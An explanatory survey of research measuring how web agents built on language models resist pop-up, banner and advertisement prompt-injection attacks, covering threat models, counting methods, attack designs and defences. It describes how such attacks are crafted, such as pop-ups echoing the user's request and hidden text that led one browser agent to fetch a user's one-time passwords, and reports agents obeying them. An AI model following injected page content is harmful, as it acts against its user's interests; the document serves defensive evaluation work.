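# Comparing how well language models resist pop-up, banner and other web-page attacks on agents

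## Web agents, the attacks they meet and what a comparison measures

A web agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read web pages and act on them. For example, if a user asks for a nonstop flight to New York on Saturday morning, the agent opens an airline's site, fills in the form and picks a fare. Such agents reached ordinary users in 2025, when Perplexity announced its Comet browser in July and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October (Vardanyan, *Building Browser Agents*, 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now offers a browser extension on every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*, 2026).

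Web pages mix a site's own content with advertisements, comments and notices from third parties. Any of these can contain text or buttons aimed at an agent, and an agent that follows them drops its task or does something its user never asked for. Researchers have measured how often this happens since 2024, and their published rates for individual models range from 0% to 100%. The rates vary with the model, the software around it, the attack and the method of counting, so a comparison of models means little unless it separates the effects of these factors.

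### One task, step by step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, write a single turn of an agent's work as a function:

aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, [Hₜ])

Here f is the model, and oₜ is what it receives of the web page at step t. The user's request is pᵤ, and pₛ is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Hₜ is the list of earlier actions, in brackets because some agents omit it. The model outputs one action, aₜ, such as a click on a particular element. Software carries out the action, the page changes, and oₜ₊₁ comes from the changed page.

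In the first turn of the flight task, the model might receive the airline's home page and the request, then output reasoning that the departure field shows the wrong city, followed by a click on that field. The page comes back with a cursor in the field, and the model outputs the name of the right city. The date, the search button, the list of fares and the passenger's details each take one or more further turns. The model cannot see the page between turns. Testers usually cap the number of turns. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), the first study of pop-ups, allowed 15 on desktop tasks and 30 on websites.

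In the formula, only f is the model. Everything else, apart from the user's request, comes from the scaffold, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory, action format and way of presenting pages. For example, *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) uses a system prompt that requires replies in a fixed data format and lists three inputs the model will get at each step: a record of all earlier thoughts and actions, a text outline of the page, and a screenshot with numbers drawn on it. Another developer's scaffold might keep no record or send no screenshot.

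Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, argues that the model no longer limits what agents can do and that design decisions in the scaffold determine whether they succeed. He reports about 85% success on a set of 53 browser challenges, against about 50% for earlier agents. But the earlier figures come from other people's tests, so a stronger model may account for part of the gain. Even so, testing one model in two scaffolds means testing two different agents.

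### How a page reaches the model

A model receives a web page only in the form its scaffold provides, and this page view can take several forms. Vardanyan compares the main ones, drawing on a year of running an agent on real sites.

| Page view | What the model receives | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the visible part of the page | Small, crowded targets, such as the days in a calendar |
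| Screenshot with numbered elements (Set-of-Mark) | The same picture with a numbered box around each clickable element | Dense pages, where the boxes overlap and hide the content |
| HTML | The page's source code | Long pages, where markup buries the meaning |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the page's elements and labels, made for screen readers | Buttons without labels, and boxes that lie on top of other elements |

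Some scaffolds instead boil the page down to plain text or Markdown, and many send a picture and a text list together.

Vardanyan shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. Set-of-Mark combines text and image. In the version that *ScienceBoard* (2025) describes, the software takes the elements from the accessibility tree and draws a numbered frame around each one on the screenshot. The model can then answer "click 5" without estimating a pixel position, and the scaffold looks up which element has that number. A single type of page view can also vary in detail. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows one shop's dashboard as a rich and as a simple accessibility tree, and only the rich version records that a certain button opens a menu.

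An agent's page view determines what an attacker can show the model. A box that covers half the page is obvious in a screenshot but may add only a few lines to a long accessibility tree. Vardanyan warns that an agent working from such a tree may keep clicking elements behind an open dialog. Conversely, a page's text and code can contain instructions that don't appear on screen. Vardanyan describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions for Comet in white text on a white background and in HTML comments, which browsers never display. The user saw nothing, and Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

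### Injections, pop-ups and banners

Brave's demonstration was an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions, hidden or visible, in content that the agent reads but someone other than its user wrote. It is called indirect because the attacker puts the text in a web page instead of typing it to the model. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the method in 2023. The attack works because the user's request and the page's text arrive in the same input, and the model has to judge which words to obey and which to treat only as information.

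A pop-up attack places a clickable box on the agent's screen to make the agent click it or follow its instructions instead of doing its task. A banner attack does this through an advertisement or notice that is part of the page layout. Both usually contain an injected instruction, so most are indirect prompt injections placed in a particular part of the page. *LoginTrap* (2026) classifies pop-ups, banners and advertisements as visual injection, separate from attacks through text and page structure. This matches the definition used by Zhang and colleagues, in which a pop-up is a clickable malicious image. But the classification doesn't suit the attacks in *DoomArena*, a framework for testing agents by Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025). Its banners carry the instruction in descriptions meant for screen readers, and its pop-ups carry it in hidden content. The agents in its web tests received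 only the accessibility tree, with no images. Two studies that report a rate for "pop-ups" can therefore be measuring quite different attacks.

### Who can put them there

A site's owner can do whatever the site's code allows, including opening a pop-up over any page. Liu and colleagues classify the 2024 pop-up attack as one by a site owner, and they count someone who has taken over a site as its owner. An outsider can get similar power through cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets a stranger's script run on a page as if the site had supplied it. Zhang and colleagues list this route along with buying an advertising slot and emailing the user a clickable image.

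Advertisers have far less freedom. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) restrict the attacker to the text, images and links that an advertising network would deliver, with no code. The advertiser cannot place the ad just anywhere on the screen, hide text from people, or make anything happen on the page itself. A click can only open another page. Commenters, reviewers and marketplace sellers have even less freedom, since they can only fill in the fields that the site gives them. But *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that text in a comment reaches every kind of agent, whereas words inside an image reach only agents that process images.

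None of these people controls the model, the scaffold or the user's request, and in the usual "black-box" setting they do not know them either. An advertiser does not know whether the next visitor will be a person, an agent that reads screenshots or an agent that reads HTML, or what the user has asked an agent to do. Wang and colleagues object to the first pop-up study for this reason, because its standard attack used the wording of the user's own request. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that existing tests often set up unrealistic scenarios or give the attacker too much power.

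Researchers who build defences, by contrast, tend to assume that the attacker does not run the site. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes an honest site owner, arguing that a malicious site is unsafe to visit whatever the agent does, since the page can cause harm merely by loading. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) also trusts the site's operator and treats commenters, reviewers, forum users, outside sellers and advertisers as the possible attackers. In *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), the attacker controls some of the content on a page but has no special access to the site, the user or the agent. Even an honest company's script may deliver the attacker's text.

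A pop-up test that gives the attacker a site owner's control over the page measures a threat that many defenders have ruled out of scope. It is still a fair stress test of a model, but its attack success rate is weak evidence of what someone who buys ad space could achieve.

### The flight again, with a pop-up

If a pop-up is added to the airline's home page and the task is run again, the request, model and system prompt stay the same. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, only the observation changes, from oₜ to o′ₜ, and the damage appears in the output, a′ₜ = f(o′ₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, [Hₜ]). The pop-up has a button and a line of text that presents clicking it as part of the task, so the model has to choose between that button and the departure field.

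Zhang and colleagues recorded a very similar pop-up attack on the home page of Delta Air Lines, where an agent had to look up flights from New York to Columbus, Ohio. On the clean page, the agent reasoned that it should change the departure field, which showed San Jose, and clicked there. With the pop-up present, its written reasoning still correctly named that field and the purpose of the click, but the screen coordinates in its action followed the pop-up's instruction. A check of the reasoning alone would have missed the error. In other runs, the reasoning also mentioned the pop-up and treated clicking its "OK" button as the natural next step.

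Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker completely controls the page that opens after the click, which makes further deception easier. But the agent may also leave that page, return to the airline's site and book the flight. An attack can therefore succeed even when the agent completes its task, and agents can also fail tasks when there is no attack.

### Two rates and ten tasks

Testers therefore need at least two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed. The clean success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. Suppose two agents each try ten flight bookings, first on clean pages and then with a pop-up on the search results page.

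| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings completed on clean pages | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Clean success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Tasks in which the agent reaches the pop-up | 10 | 4 |
| Tasks in which it clicks the pop-up | 4 | 2 |
| ASR, counted over all ten tasks | 40% | 20% |
| ASR, counted over pop-ups reached | 40% | 50% |

B clicks the pop-up half the time when it meets it, but it mostly gets lost before it reaches the search results, so counting all ten tasks makes it look twice as robust as A. A low clean success rate is the first sign of this problem. Real tests have the same problem. In its tests of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic found that fewer attacks reached the older model Claude Opus 4.5 because of the way it browsed, but it still had the highest share of successful attacks.

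The example counts tasks, as Boisvert and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues count individual steps, and other testers count attempts or scenarios, so readers need to know the unit behind each ASR before comparing them.

### Which model, or which product?

A comparison can measure how robust the models themselves are, with the same scaffold, page view and attacks for each. It can also measure how safe the finished products are to use, including safeguards outside the model, namely filters and classifiers that inspect pages or block actions. The two results can differ greatly.

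Anthropic published both for four of its models in July 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report that accompanies a new model). The test had 129 browser scenarios and allowed ten attempts at each. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, people whose job is to break systems. Every model ran in the scaffold of Claude Cowork, one of the company's agent products, and the figures here are for thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it acts. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. With the strongest safeguards on, one of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and none succeeded against the other three models.

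With those safeguards on, the gap between models shrank from more than thirtyfold to one attempt, so this test gives someone choosing a model in Cowork almost no reason to prefer one of the four. A developer who builds an agent on the bare model without adding filters faces something much closer to the full gap. Anthropic notes that Cowork never runs without safeguards, so the higher rates measured without them don't apply to Cowork customers.

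The two questions are easier to confuse in comparisons between companies. On another benchmark in the same system card, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and reached its competitors' models through their public access points, which may have safeguards built in. A competitor's published rate could therefore be for a model alone or for a model plus filters, and readers can't tell which. Hidden filters would only make the competitors look better, so they cannot explain why Opus 5 did best, but they could easily have changed the order of the models behind it.

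## Pop-up attacks and the first comparison of models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested five models against the same pop-up attack. Every model clicked the pop-up on more than 60% of the steps where it appeared. Those models are now outdated, and their click rates don't apply to current models. But later testers still reuse the attack, and the researchers' experiments with different versions of the pop-up explain a good deal about why agents click.

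### How the 2024 test worked

The pop-up had four parts. A heading, which the researchers call the attention hook, made the box look relevant. In the standard version, GPT-4o wrote it by shortening the user's request to a few words, so a request to rename a browser profile produced a heading that named that change. An instruction to click appeared under the heading, with the pop-up's screen coordinates or element number. The information banner, a strip along the bottom, read "OK" and made the box look like an ordinary dialog. Agents that read an accessibility tree also received a text description of the pop-up, which repeated the heading and the instruction.

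The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. OSWorld has tasks on a desktop computer, and VisualWebArena has tasks on imitation websites that require the agent to look at images. Zhang and colleagues used 50 OSWorld tasks that agents had completed in an earlier run without attacks, and 72 easy VisualWebArena tasks that another group had selected. On OSWorld, they tested each model with screenshots alone, and again with numbered elements on the screenshot plus the accessibility tree. On VisualWebArena, they used only numbered elements and text. They set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation in the models' output.

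At each step, the software searched the screen for the largest rectangle free of text and page elements, and drew a pop-up inside it if there was room. The pop-up therefore covered nothing the agent needed, and the agent could ignore it and still finish its task. If the agent clicked the pop-up, the software discarded the click, and the next screen could also have a pop-up. The ASR counts only the steps with a pop-up on screen.

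### Five models, two different winners

The table gives the ASR over steps, with the clean success rate over tasks in brackets.

| Model | OSWorld, screenshots | OSWorld, numbered elements and text | VisualWebArena, numbered elements and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% (18.0%) | 91.8% (52.0%) | 78.0% (50.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% (8.0%) | 91.2% (6.0%) | 62.1% (63.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% (6.0%) | 88.7% (18.0%) | 70.1% (48.6%) |
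| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100.0% (22.0%) | 95.3% (44.0%) | 78.4% (54.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.0% (22.0%) | 94.8% (58.0%) | 76.8% (50.0%) |

The model with the lowest ASR depended on the benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest in both OSWorld settings, but GPT-4o had the lowest on VisualWebArena. GPT-4o's ASR was eight points below Gemini's on VisualWebArena and almost 16 points above it with OSWorld screenshots. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ASR in all three settings, though by less than half a point on VisualWebArena.

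Gemini's 80.0% should be read with some caution, because Gemini completed only 6% of the screenshot tasks even when there was no attack, and a model that clicks inaccurately can miss a pop-up by accident. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o was nearly as poor at those tasks and still clicked the pop-up on 95.8% of steps. GPT-4o's result on VisualWebArena is more convincing, because it also completed the most tasks there when there was no attack. The table has no error margins, so gaps of two or three points between models deserve little weight.

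Under attack, no model completed more than 10% of the OSWorld tasks, while all five completed 43% to 49% of the VisualWebArena tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to task length. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, so even an agent that keeps clicking the pop-up can finish with a few correct actions. They add that the harm is much greater than these success rates suggest, because a real pop-up could have sent the agent to another site or started a download.

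### What made the agents click

In the follow-up experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The two OSWorld columns below can be compared with each other, but the last column differs in both model and tasks. All figures are ASRs over steps.

| Version of the test | OSWorld, screenshots | OSWorld, numbered elements and text | VisualWebArena, numbered elements and text |
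|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Half-size pop-up | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Heading guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Virus alert as heading | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| "Click here" instead of a target | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| "Advertisement" instead of "OK" | 66.5% | 77.9% | over 55% |
| Prompt warns against pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
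| Prompt also warns against click instructions | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

Agents almost never clicked the blank pop-up used as a control, so the text caused the clicks on the other pop-ups. Halving the size of the pop-up had little effect on how often agents clicked, as long as the text stayed readable.

Much of the pop-ups' effect depended on knowing the user's request. When a language model had to guess the request from the screen, the ASR fell to 53.9% with screenshots and to 8.0% on VisualWebArena. Few real attackers know the request, so the standard rates overstate what most of them could have achieved against these models. Attackers could probably have done better than the guessed headings, though, because the researchers used a single short prompt and gave the guessing model no browsing history or user profile.

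When GPT-4 Turbo had only screenshots, the pop-up with a virus alert worked almost as well as the one based on the user's own request, but it worked much less well when the model also had the accessibility tree. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text helped the model resist the alert when it arrived as text, while with only a screenshot the model tended to "resolve" the alert by clicking. They did not test this explanation, but the experiment does show that one model can resist the same alert poorly or fairly well, depending on how it receives the page.

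"Click here" gives the opposite pattern. With screenshots alone, the agent had to work out the pop-up's position, which GPT-4 Turbo did badly. With numbered elements, it could read the number off the box. The 11.3% therefore reflects inaccurate clicking more than good judgement, and newer models click more accurately. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, with screenshots alone and pop-ups that gave no coordinates. The model carried out the attacker's action in 92.0% of runs.

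In another version, the 2024 pop-up told the agent to click a random place or element. The ASR dropped to between 4.1% and 13.7%, but it counts only clicks on the pop-up, so it leaves out cases where the agent obeyed by clicking elsewhere. On VisualWebArena, these clicks took the agent off course, and it completed only 34.7% of its tasks, compared with 45.8% under the standard attack.

The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues read 50 passages from successful attacks on OSWorld for each of the two page views, and 88% and 90% of them mentioned the target that the pop-up had named. Agents with screenshots alone mentioned the "OK" strip in 52% of passages and the heading in 2%. Agents with numbered elements and text mentioned the strip in 6% and the heading in 62%. Which part of a pop-up matters therefore depends partly on the scaffold.

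Labels and warnings did little to stop agents from clicking pop-ups. Agents still clicked most pop-ups when the word "advertisement" replaced "OK". Removing the text description from the accessibility tree lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on OSWorld from 91.8% to 68.1%, while adding an advertising notice lowered it only to 77.1%. A line in the system prompt telling the agent to ignore pop-ups had no useful effect. Adding a second line about click instructions lowered the ASR on OSWorld, but task success stayed far below its level on pages without pop-ups.

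Repeating the warning at every step lowered the ASR further. When the researchers then reworded the pop-up slightly, the agent clicked on only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) reports that agents with an explicit warning still reasoned that pop-ups were legitimate links. Adding sample cases with reasoning about suspicious elements to the prompt worked better, reducing the ASR for pop-ups by at least 91.2%.

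Timing and the choice of tasks also affected the results. When the first pop-up appeared only after the seventh step, the attack success rate on OSWorld fell from 93.3% to 80.4% with screenshots and from 91.8% to 88.1% with numbered elements. The researchers guess that a history of normal actions made the agent less susceptible. Attacks often failed when the user wanted information already on the page or had named a familiar tool such as the terminal. A test with many such tasks would make every model look more robust.

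### Few reruns on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original test on the leading models of 2026. Later researchers have mostly used pop-ups to test defences. *Prismata* (2026), for example, adapts three kinds of pop-up from earlier work to evaluate a system that protects web agents. Anthropic's browser tests of July 2026 cover newer models but were not specific to pop-ups.

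In a test from April 2025 that still used models from 2024, Boisvert and colleagues measured a per-task attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4% for GPT-4o and 88.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a copy of Reddit. Neither model completed any of the Reddit tasks with the pop-up present. On shopping tasks in the same benchmark, with the same kind of attack, Claude was the more vulnerable of the two.

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a rerun on 2025 models. It tested nine models on imitation websites, giving them screenshots with numbered elements and a text list of those elements. Each model had 30 pop-up tasks, five on each of six sites, and an attack counted as successful if it achieved the attacker's final goal.

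| Model | Successful pop-up attacks, of 30 tasks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 30 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 96.7% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 93.3% |
| Seed-1.5-VL | 27 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 86.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 24 | 80.0% |
| Aguvis | 23 | 76.7% |

The newer general models did no better than GPT-4o, which was over a year old by then. But each task is worth 3.3 points, and only three tasks separate GPT-5 from GPT-4o, so the order among the general models could easily be due to chance. The test is good evidence that pop-ups still worked on leading models in 2025, but it doesn't reliably show which of those models resisted best.

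*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested agents with working pop-ups. Its software changes the web traffic on its way to the agent, so the pop-up is part of the page and clicking it leads to another site. The pop-up offered a prize unrelated to the user's request. Across 112 tasks on copies of popular websites, GPT-4o clicked in 97.3%, the open model Qwen2.5-VL in 86.6%, and GPT-OSS, an open model that reads only text, in 98.2%. Some agents then recognised that they had landed on a fake site and tried to leave, but they typically did not end up back where they had started. Others carried on with the task on the fake site, including one that searched it for a laptop.

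GPT-4o's 97.3% is surprisingly high given that, in the 2024 experiments, it clicked the virus alert, which was also unrelated to the request, on only 1.1% of steps. The first figure is a share of tasks, and one click is enough to fail a task, while the second is a share of steps. The agent may also have had no way to get past the pop-up in the test that produced the 97.3%. Kara and colleagues prefer that the agent report the task as infeasible, and they note that agents typically responded correctly to harmless pop-ups with a close button.

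### Pop-ups that cannot be closed

The pop-ups in the 2024 test had no close button, and the only thing that looked like a button was "OK". An agent trying to dismiss the pop-up therefore made the same click as an agent following its instructions, and both counted as successful attacks. Because the click did nothing, an agent could repeat it at the next step and add another success to the total. Zhang and colleagues saw agents get stuck this way, clicking pop-ups again and again.

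This distorts a comparison because it doesn't affect all models equally. Suppose one model obeys every pop-up and another always tries to close them. If the pop-up has both an "accept" and a "reject" button, the first model has an ASR of 100% and the second has 0%. If it has only an "OK" button, both have 100%, and the test can't detect the difference it was meant to find. If the pop-up also blocks the page, the second model can avoid the click only by giving up its task.

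A pop-up that does close is much less useful to the attacker. *FocusAgent* (2025) describes an attempt to use pop-ups to replace the agent's goal with a similar one. Once an agent had closed the pop-up, the next page view contained no trace of the attack, and the agents mostly ignored what remained in their memory. The researchers therefore switched to banners, which stay on the page.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, built a fairer version as one category of a larger test on desktop computers. During each of 50 tasks, a small model examines the last three screenshots and describes what the agent is doing. GPT-4o then writes a pop-up to fit that description, such as a claim that the agent needs authorisation to continue. One button accepts the claim and the other rejects it. Both close the pop-up, but only clicking the accept button counts as a successful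 attack. Each model attempted every task three times, and a task counted against the model if the attack succeeded in any of the three runs.

| Model | Tasks with a successful pop-up attack in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 96% |
| OpenCUA-7B, 32B and 72B | 100% each |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% |

When pop-ups offered a proper way to refuse, Opus 4.5 resisted them better than the other models did. In the written reasoning that Ding and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 considered where a box had come from, concluded that the box was not a genuine Chrome dialog and dismissed it, while Sonnet 4.5 took the same kind of box for a real system message. The gap between these two models was wider for pop-ups than for any of the other eleven categories of harm in the benchmark. Most of the other models still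 failed nearly every time, so the lack of a close button cannot be the main reason for the high failure rates in earlier tests.

The three-run rule raises all these figures. If each run were an independent trial with the same risk on every task, a 44% rate would correspond to about 18% per run. The pop-ups are also written during the task, and their text depends on what the agent has just done, so no two models face exactly the same pop-ups. That variation probably doesn't explain a difference of 50 points between models, but it might explain a difference of five.

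### When only closing the box counts

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, raise another objection to the 2024 test. It places pop-ups in empty parts of the screen, which they call unrealistic. Their pop-ups cover part or nearly all of the page. They combined three sizes, two font colours and two kinds of text (related or unrelated to the request) to make twelve types, and added each type to 200 screenshots. The model receives one screenshot and outputs which button to press. Only closing the pop-up counts as a successful defence.

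Without any defence, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 18.9% of pop-ups with unrelated text and 14.8% of those with related text. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B closed 68.6% and 60.8%. Related text was more effective against both models, as in 2024. Larger pop-ups lowered Qwen's rate but raised LLaVA's. With plain black, unrelated text, Qwen closed 20.6% of small pop-ups and 13.1% of large ones, while LLaVA closed 64.3% and 70.9%. A direct warning to ignore pop-ups raised Qwen's rate for unrelated text to 39.5% and cut LLaVA's to 28.7%, so adding such a warning to the shared prompt can change which model ranks higher. The prompt gives the close icon as its first example of a valid answer, so a model that merely copied the example would look robust. Copying, rather than good judgement, may explain LLaVA's high rates without a defence.

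*LaSM* is named after its defence, which multiplies the weights in a band of layers, mostly in the middle of the network, by a factor slightly above 1. To find the band, Yan and colleagues first scale every layer, then narrow the band from one end and then the other until the share of correct answers falls. They tested the defence on six open models with a separate set of pop-up screenshots.

| Model | Pop-ups closed, no defence | Pop-ups closed, with LaSM |
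|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 15.2% | 29.9% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 13.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 2.8% | 45.4% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 1.9% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.9% | 23.2% |

The model that performs best of the six without the defence ranks fifth with it. The defence requires access to a model's weights, so people who use a closed model through a company's servers can't apply it.

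Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give an ASR, because an agent that ignores the pop-up and carries on with its task counts as a failure here, although the attacker gains nothing. Yan and colleagues found that agents in the middle of typing almost always ignored the pop-up and carried on. The pop-up's position also affects the rate. In a further test on phone tasks, OS-Atlas closed 19.6% of pop-ups at the top of the screen and 38.8% of identical ones at the bottom.

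### Pop-ups that the agent needs

If closing a pop-up is always counted as correct, a model that closes every pop-up gets a perfect score, even though it could not log in through a dialog. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that login dialogs, save prompts and system notifications are a normal part of using a computer, and that an attacker can imitate them closely enough to fool people.

The November 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues uses such imitations. Its pop-ups look like routine requests to sign in again, pass a security check, allow notifications or add a browser extension. The visible text contains nothing harmful, and the address behind the button appears only in the page's HTML. An attack succeeds if the agent requests the attacker's file, types into the attacker's sign-in page or grants the attacker permission. Qwen3-VL-8B had an ASR over runs of 92.0% with screenshots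 alone and 89.3% when it also received a list of the page's elements.

The 2024 pop-ups, by comparison, were all variations on one template that openly told the agent to click, and only clicks were measured. An experienced person would have recognised them at once. The text of the newer ones gives a model little evidence of an attack, so a high ASR is weaker evidence that the model was careless.

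Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also trained a small detector on their attack pages, and the ASR fell to zero. They then replaced the pop-ups with legitimate, harmless notices. The detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of these pages when the agent used screenshots alone and on 76.7% when it also had the element list, up from 1.1% in both settings before the training. It had largely learned to flag any pop-up. A model can likewise reject every pop-up, and it would then rank first on a test in which every pop-up is an attack.

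## Banners and advertisements as attacks

A pop-up interrupts the agent and has to be dealt with, whereas a banner stays in the page layout whether or not the agent reacts and usually leaves the rest of the page usable. An agent can therefore defeat a banner attack by continuing with its task. The attacker is typically an advertiser who buys space through an advertising network and seldom knows what the user has asked for. The 2024 pop-ups depended heavily on knowing the user's request, so banners should be the weaker attack.

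An attacker who doesn't know an agent's task can target a step that almost every task includes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a banner that contains a fake cookie notice. Agents often have to deal with these notices before they can use a site. The banner's format limits what an attacker can do. A static banner consists of an image and a link, while an HTML5 banner can contain a whole section of a web page.

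### An advertisement for an unknown task

In AdInject, Wang and colleagues allowed the attacker to do only what an advertiser could do. They also ruled out testing an ad on the agents beforehand, so one ad had to work on all of them. They copied the display formats of Google AdSense, and their software inserted the ads as the browser loaded each page. The ads were therefore real page elements and could appear in every page view.

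The standard ad claimed to be blocking content needed for the task and offered a link to close it. To tailor a second version to the site, GPT-4o received a screenshot and the accessibility tree of the homepage, listed the ten most likely visitor tasks, and rewrote the ad to mention them. On a classified ads site, the new text mentioned searching by keyword and contacting sellers.

The tests used 72 VisualWebArena tasks and 43 OSWorld tasks involving a browser, each run three times. The ad appeared once per task, and clicking the ad closed it without opening another page. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks in which the agent clicked the ad. The main results below are for the standard text in a pop-up-style ad that covered about 8% of the screen. The OSWorld columns cover the 26 tasks that take place on websites.

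| Model | VisualWebArena, tree | VisualWebArena, tree and screenshot | VisualWebArena, numbered elements | OSWorld, screenshot | OSWorld, tree and screenshot | OSWorld, numbered elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 73.2% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.9% | 66.7% | 53.2% | 35.9% | 44.9% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 31.5% | 67.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% | 41.0% | 43.6% |
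| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | – | – | 24.4% | – | – |

GPT-4o's ASR was at least 26 points above that of either Claude model in every column. Neither Claude model had a consistently lower ASR than the other. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, had the lowest ASR. It also completed more of the clean website tasks than the other models did with screenshots alone, so failure to carry out tasks doesn't fully explain its low ASR. GPT-4o was also tested in R-MCTS, a scaffold that explores several courses of action before choosing one. The ad succeeded on 76.1% of the paths R-MCTS explored, but this is a share of paths and can't be compared directly with a share of tasks.

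The other 17 OSWorld tasks concern the browser itself, such as clearing its history. GPT-4o did not lead on these tasks when elements were numbered. It clicked in 86.3% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 84.3%, a difference of one run out of 51.

How often the agents clicked an ad depended heavily on its wording. When given the accessibility tree and a screenshot, neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever clicked an ordinary coffee ad or an ad containing a direct order to drop their instructions. GPT-4o clicked a virus alert in 20.8% of tasks, and Claude did so in 1.4%. With an ad worded as an offer to close itself, the rates were 93.5% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for Claude.

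But that offer also makes the high rates harder to interpret, because agents may have clicked only to close the ad, as with the "OK" button on the 2024 pop-ups. In the test, the link worked as described, and agents completed about as many tasks with the ad as without it. A real ad would have led to the attacker's page, but Wang and colleagues didn't test what agents would do there. They also acknowledge that an advertising platform might have blocked the ad.

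Fitting the ad to the site by mentioning plausible tasks narrowed the gap between models. When agents received only the accessibility tree, the attack success rate rose from 37.9% to 63.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 79.2% against GPT-4o, reducing the difference from 35.3 to 15.3 percentage points.

Only one experiment compared the pop-up style with banners. With numbered elements, apparently using GPT-4o, the ASR was 94.0% for the pop-up style, 81.0% for sidebar ads and 77.3% for banners. The sidebar figure includes some pop-ups, because sites without a sidebar showed the pop-up instead. Banners were a little weaker than the pop-up style, but size had a larger effect. Shrinking the pop-up-style ad to 4% of the screen cut its ASR to 38.0%.

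Telling the agent not to interact with ads left the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4o above 92%. A warning that named the closing button lowered it to 56.9% when placed beside the user's request, but only to 89.4% when placed in the system prompt. The "advertisement" label on the 2024 pop-ups had been similarly ineffective.

### Banners that agents never click

Ads can also fail because agents don't treat them as something to click. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) studied this on a copy of the website of the Austrian newspaper *Tiroler Tageszeitung*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ran in Browser Use, an open-source scaffold that relies mainly on the page's code. OpenAI's Operator, a finished agent product, worked from screenshots.

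When the user wanted a subscription, the agents clicked either a strip at the bottom of the page or the "Subscribe" link at the top. None clicked the side banners, which led to the same offer. The researchers then removed the strip and changed the side banners' markup. The table shows how many times out of ten runs each model then clicked a side banner.

| Version of the side banners | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
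|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a button inside the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real HTML button over the image | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Description in an accessibility label | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ordinary text placed off screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

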